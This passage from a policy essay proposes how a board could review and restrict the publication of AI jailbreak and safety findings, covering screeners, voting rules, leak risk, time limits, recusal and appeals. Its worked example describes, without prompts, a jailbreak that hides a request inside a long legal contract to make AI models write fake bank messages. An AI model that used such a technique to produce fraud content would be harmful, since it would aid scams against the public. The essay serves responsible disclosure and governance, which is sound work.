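or 200 hours a member, about four a week. Ten hours a case is realistic. Vishwarupe and colleagues budget 200 to 300 hours for their panel to review five papers, which works out at between 6 and 12 hours per member per paper.

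This sum understates the screeners' influence. Wasil and colleagues expect that board members could often clear a paper after reading its abstract, and that only three to ten of a company's releases would need full review. But if a screener clears a dangerous paper, the full board never votes on it.

Suppose 10 of the 400 submissions a year are harmful. A screener recognises 80% of these and wrongly refers 3% of the harmless ones, so the board gets 8 harmful and about 12 harmless cases. The screener misses the other two harmful papers. A board of nine independent members, each wrong 20% of the time, would wrongly release only about one more every six years. A second screener who can also refer cases would catch most of the harmful papers the first one missed.

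| Screeners | Members on each case | Harmful findings released a year | Harmless findings withheld a year | Members' hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Nine | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1,800 |
| Two | Nine | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2,900 |
| Two | Three | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1,000 |

A board with two screeners and panels of three would release fewer harmful findings than one with a single screener and all nine members, and it would take little more than half as long. It would also withhold ten times as many harmless findings. These figures assume that the screeners make independent mistakes. In practice, two engineers may overlook the same danger, so the second screener should have a different background from the first.

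*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests speeding up such reviews with automated classifiers. An AI model could serve as an extra screener, but not if that meant sending an unpublished jailbreak to a company whose model is vulnerable to it. The board should also audit some of the papers its screeners clear. If it audited a quarter of them, the limit in the American pathogen policy, it would find a paper that the single screener had wrongly cleared about once every two years.

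### What may members see?

Under the NeurIPS proposal, panel members would read sensitive files in a secure environment run by an outside host, such as a government AI institute. The host would log their access, and members could not keep copies. They would not learn who wrote the paper, which would make it harder to favour a friend or a famous laboratory. But members who don't know whose paper it is can't tell whether they have a conflict of interest, so the host would have to check.

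Not every board member needs to see all the material in a case. If each person who sees a set of working prompts has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it, and all nine members see the prompts in 20 cases a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 16%. If only two members see them, it falls to about 4%. The fraud investigator needs to know what the prompts make a model do, and how reliably, but she can judge the risk to victims without seeing the exact wording.

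The other members would then depend on the two who had seen the prompts, so the board also needs technical staff who can test a finding themselves. They may be the first to test it independently. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. The sample was tiny and he coded it alone, but the result is still a good reason not to assume that a jailbreak works as its finders say. NIST's experience with the random-number generator is a reason not to rely on a developer's account either.

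### What do members vote on?

The charter should set the number of votes needed for release before any cases arrive. In the earlier example, a nine-member board that considered a wrongful release nine times as bad as a wrongful withholding needed six votes. Schuett and colleagues warn that if the required majority or quorum is too high, a board may be unable to adopt decisions. But if release requires only a majority of those present, three members of a nine-member board could release a finding when only five attend.

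A vote for or against publication would also leave out the options in between. Navaie's disclosure ladder has four levels: full publication, redaction, controlled access and delayed release. A board can combine these, for example by publishing a paper with its prompts redacted and giving the prompts to a few researchers.

Suppose four members of a nine-member board want full publication, three want redaction and two want to publish nothing. If the most popular option wins, the board publishes everything, even though five members think that is too dangerous. The board would do better to choose the most open option that at least six members can accept. In this example, that is redaction, which seven members accept, assuming those who want full publication prefer a redacted paper to none.

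### How long can the board take?

A board has less to protect as other people become able to make the same discovery. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long downloadable models take to catch up with the best closed models offered to the public. When the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, it had a score that a closed model had first reached 64 days earlier. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading downloadable model, and the gap had grown to 93 days.

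This matters most for findings that require a very capable model, such as a new kind of cyberattack that a team discovered using a leading company's system. About three months later, anyone with enough computing power could look for the same attack using a downloadable model, and no company could monitor them or cut off their access. If a board took three months to decide, others might already have found the attack.

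The limit is only approximate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 8–10 months on tests with private questions, but 4–6 months on tests with public ones. Companies' unreleased models may be further ahead, which would give a board more time for findings about them. A board may have much less time for an ordinary jailbreak, since a person can find one by chance without a powerful model.

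Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone else will make a discovery within 93 days, and that the risk is the same every day. After a two-week review, the chance that somebody else has found it is 10%. After 30 days it is 20%, and after six months, roughly how long the bird flu papers took, it is 74%. Wasil and colleagues suggest two weeks as a possible limit, which seems right for a jailbreak. Meta's Oversight Board requires eight weeks' notice for meetings in person but only two days' notice for remote ones, so a board with the same rules could hardly keep to a two-week limit unless it met remotely.

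The board would have far more time if teams consulted it before starting a project. Wasil and colleagues encourage this because changing a project is easier than withholding a finished paper.

### What happens if the board can't decide?

During the two weeks, the board should keep the finding private but warn the developers who can repair it. If members still can't agree, the board should extend the restriction, but only briefly.

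Wasil and colleagues suggest a useful way to end a restriction. A team would store a time-stamped copy of its paper in a private, encrypted archive, and publish it when another team published much the same result. The timestamp would show who found the result first. Robert Hooke did something similar in the seventeenth century when he published his law of springs as an anagram.

If everyone followed this rule, each team would be waiting for another to publish. The archive therefore also needs a time limit after which the team may go ahead, and Wasil and colleagues include one. For most jailbreaks, a restriction could lapse after 30 days unless enough members voted to renew it. But a finding that would help someone make a pathogen shouldn't become public because a committee failed to agree. In such a case, an expired restriction should go to a new panel while the material stays private.

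### When should members step aside?

The NeurIPS proposal would require a panel member to step aside if she had written a paper with one of the authors in the past five years, received money from their organisation in the past two, or had a close relative working there. AI safety is a small field, so recusal rules this strict could remove several of the best-qualified members from a case. The FDA's experience suggests that a board can lose too much expertise this way.

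Recusals can also change the voting rule by accident. If release takes six votes and two of the nine members step aside, six of the remaining seven must agree. With independent members who are each right 80% of the time, the board would then withhold 42% of harmless findings instead of 9%. A better rule would require a margin of three votes, so 6–3 or 5–2 would be enough. Those two results are equally strong evidence if the members are equally reliable and independent. Under this rule, the seven remaining members would withhold 15% of harmless findings. Substitutes would also work, if the board could find them in time.

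### Reasons and appeals

Navaie would have the committee sign a five-part form for every restriction, stating who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm is, whether a milder measure would work, which level of disclosure applies, and when to reconsider. A missing part would be a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log would list the committee's members, the kinds of material they had withheld, and until when.

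Panel members at NeurIPS would sign by role and publish a statement of 200 to 500 words. The proposal illustrates what they could safely disclose with an invented example, in which the panel reports that an AI judge disagreed with most human raters about 8% of the time and that the tests did not cover models working as agents. Readers could then judge how far to trust the result without seeing any prompts.

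The evidence from the FDA favours naming members and publishing their votes. But even a short public entry, such as "Attack prompts, seven developers, restricted until June", can create an attention hazard. The board could seal its reasons and votes with a timestamp, so that nobody could rewrite them, and publish them when the restriction ended.

Under Navaie's plan, anyone could challenge a restriction for being too broad or for staying in force past its review date, or challenge a committee for not being independent enough. A new committee would hear the challenge, and at least half its members would not have taken part in the original decision. It would be better if all of them were new, because people are reluctant to admit mistakes. The appeal should also cover the substance of the decision, unlike NIST's appeals process, which covered only procedure.

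An appeal against publication has to come before the paper is out. If the board waited three days before releasing anything, a member who was outvoted or an outside reviewer with access to the file would have time to appeal. The public couldn't appeal, because they wouldn't yet know about the finding.

### One case from submission to decision

Suppose three university researchers discover that hiding a request inside a long legal contract makes seven AI models write convincing fake messages from a bank. Companies host five of the models, and the other two are downloadable. The researchers want to publish their paper, prompts and code, but their funder requires them to submit them to the board first.

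They submit everything on 1 March. Two screeners refer the case to the full board, and staff privately warn the seven developers. The host checks for conflicts of interest and finds that one board member wrote a paper with one of the researchers three years ago and that another member advises an affected company. Both step aside, which leaves seven members.

By 8 March, a staff engineer has reproduced the attack on six of the seven models. One company says it needs four months to repair its model. The engineer tries a simple filter, which stops most attempts, and the company cuts its estimate to three weeks.

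Before they discuss the case, members write down their own estimates and any fact they think the others may not know. The fraud investigator writes that gangs already have good scripts in English but lack them in several other languages, and that the jailbreak works in those languages too. The board then compares four options. It rates the benefit and harm in arbitrary units, and estimates the chance that publication would lead to serious misuse.

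| Option | Benefit | Chance of serious misuse | Net value if misuse costs 100 | Net value if misuse costs 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything now | 10 | 25% | −15 | −90 |
| Publish without prompts or code now | 8 | 4% | 4 | −8 |
| Publish without prompts or code in 30 days | 6 | 1% | 5 | 2 |
| Publish nothing | 1 | 0% | 1 | 1 |

Members who put the harm from misuse at 100 and those who put it at 400 disagree about publishing the redacted paper immediately, but both groups think waiting 30 days is best. If the board could only publish everything or nothing, both would choose to publish nothing and lose most of the benefit.

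Not everyone accepts the estimates. At the remote meeting on 12 March, two members would allow the redacted paper at once and three would allow it after 30 days. The other two would publish nothing, because a delay doesn't help when nobody can recall the downloadable models. Publication after 30 days is therefore acceptable to five members and opposed by two, which meets the required margin of three.

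The board tells the researchers its decision on 15 March. Their paper will appear on 14 April without the prompts or code, which vetted researchers can request in the meantime. If another team publishes the trick first, the paper will come out immediately. The board will reconsider the prompts in September. The researchers think a month is too long, but an appeal would take two weeks, so they accept.

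The decision could still be wrong. If fraudsters work out the trick from the redacted paper, the two dissenters will look wise.

### Would something else work better?

In coordinated disclosure, a computer-security practice, researchers warn the developer first and publish later. This requires no vote and can start the same day. It is probably better than a board for a weakness in one company's hosted model, because a board would only add delay.

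But publishing a repair can reveal the flaw it fixes. An October 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM 5.3, a downloadable model, turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A developer that publishes a repair's code may therefore have only hours to get it to users. A board should leave routine cases to coordinated disclosure and concentrate on those where developers disagree or a repair is impossible.

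A government regulator could bind people who would never agree to follow a board's decisions. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes that high-risk organisations and researchers submit their results to an authority before publishing. It cites two American laws as precedents. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapon design secret by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government block the publication of some patent applications. But the proposed authority would enforce a ban on certain research, which is a narrower task than weighing the benefits of a jailbreak paper against its harms.

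Legal power doesn't remove the time limit either. In 1979 the American government got a court order to stop *The Progressive* from printing its hydrogen bomb article, then dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A regulator could also have its own interests, such as keeping a weakness secret so that its government's intelligence agencies can use it.

Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, argues that AI governance must be representative, transparent and accountable, and that both companies and officials fall short. Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development, and objects that the companies' planned Standards Authority, unlike FINRA, would answer to no federal agency. This is a good argument for giving a public body power over a release board, perhaps to hear final appeals,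 but a weaker one for having officials decide every case.

An expert panel is the strongest alternative to a mixed board. Its members could understand a file quickly, and fewer people would need access to secrets. The calculations about group size suggest that five good specialists can outperform nine less knowledgeable people. However, specialists have no special authority to decide how many fraud victims are acceptable in exchange for faster repairs. If they all come from AI research, they may also overlook the same things about criminals.

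Randomly chosen citizens could settle questions of values in advance, and experts could then apply the answers. In 2016 and 2017, 99 randomly selected Irish citizens and a judge spent five weekends considering their country's abortion law. They recommended loosening it, and voters did so in a 2018 referendum. A similar assembly could decide how much worse it is to wrongly release a paper than to wrongly withhold one, or when users have a right to a warning. It could work in public because it would discuss invented examples instead of jailbreaks that still work, and it could take months without delaying any paper.

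The assembly would have to be fairly large. If 60% of the public favoured a stricter rule, a random group of 100 would have a majority for it about 97% of the time, but a group of 12 would have one only 67% of the time. Citizens who heard only from AI companies, or only from people who fear AI, could get a distorted view, so the choice of speakers would matter as much as it did at the bird flu meeting.

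Principles would still leave the experts with difficult judgements. If citizens chose a ratio of nine to one, the panel could publish only when it thought the chance of net harm was below 10%. A panel that wanted to publish could persuade itself that the chance was 9%. Two lay members on the panel could at least ask how it reached that number, and a second panel could estimate the chance from the same file without knowing the first panel's answer.
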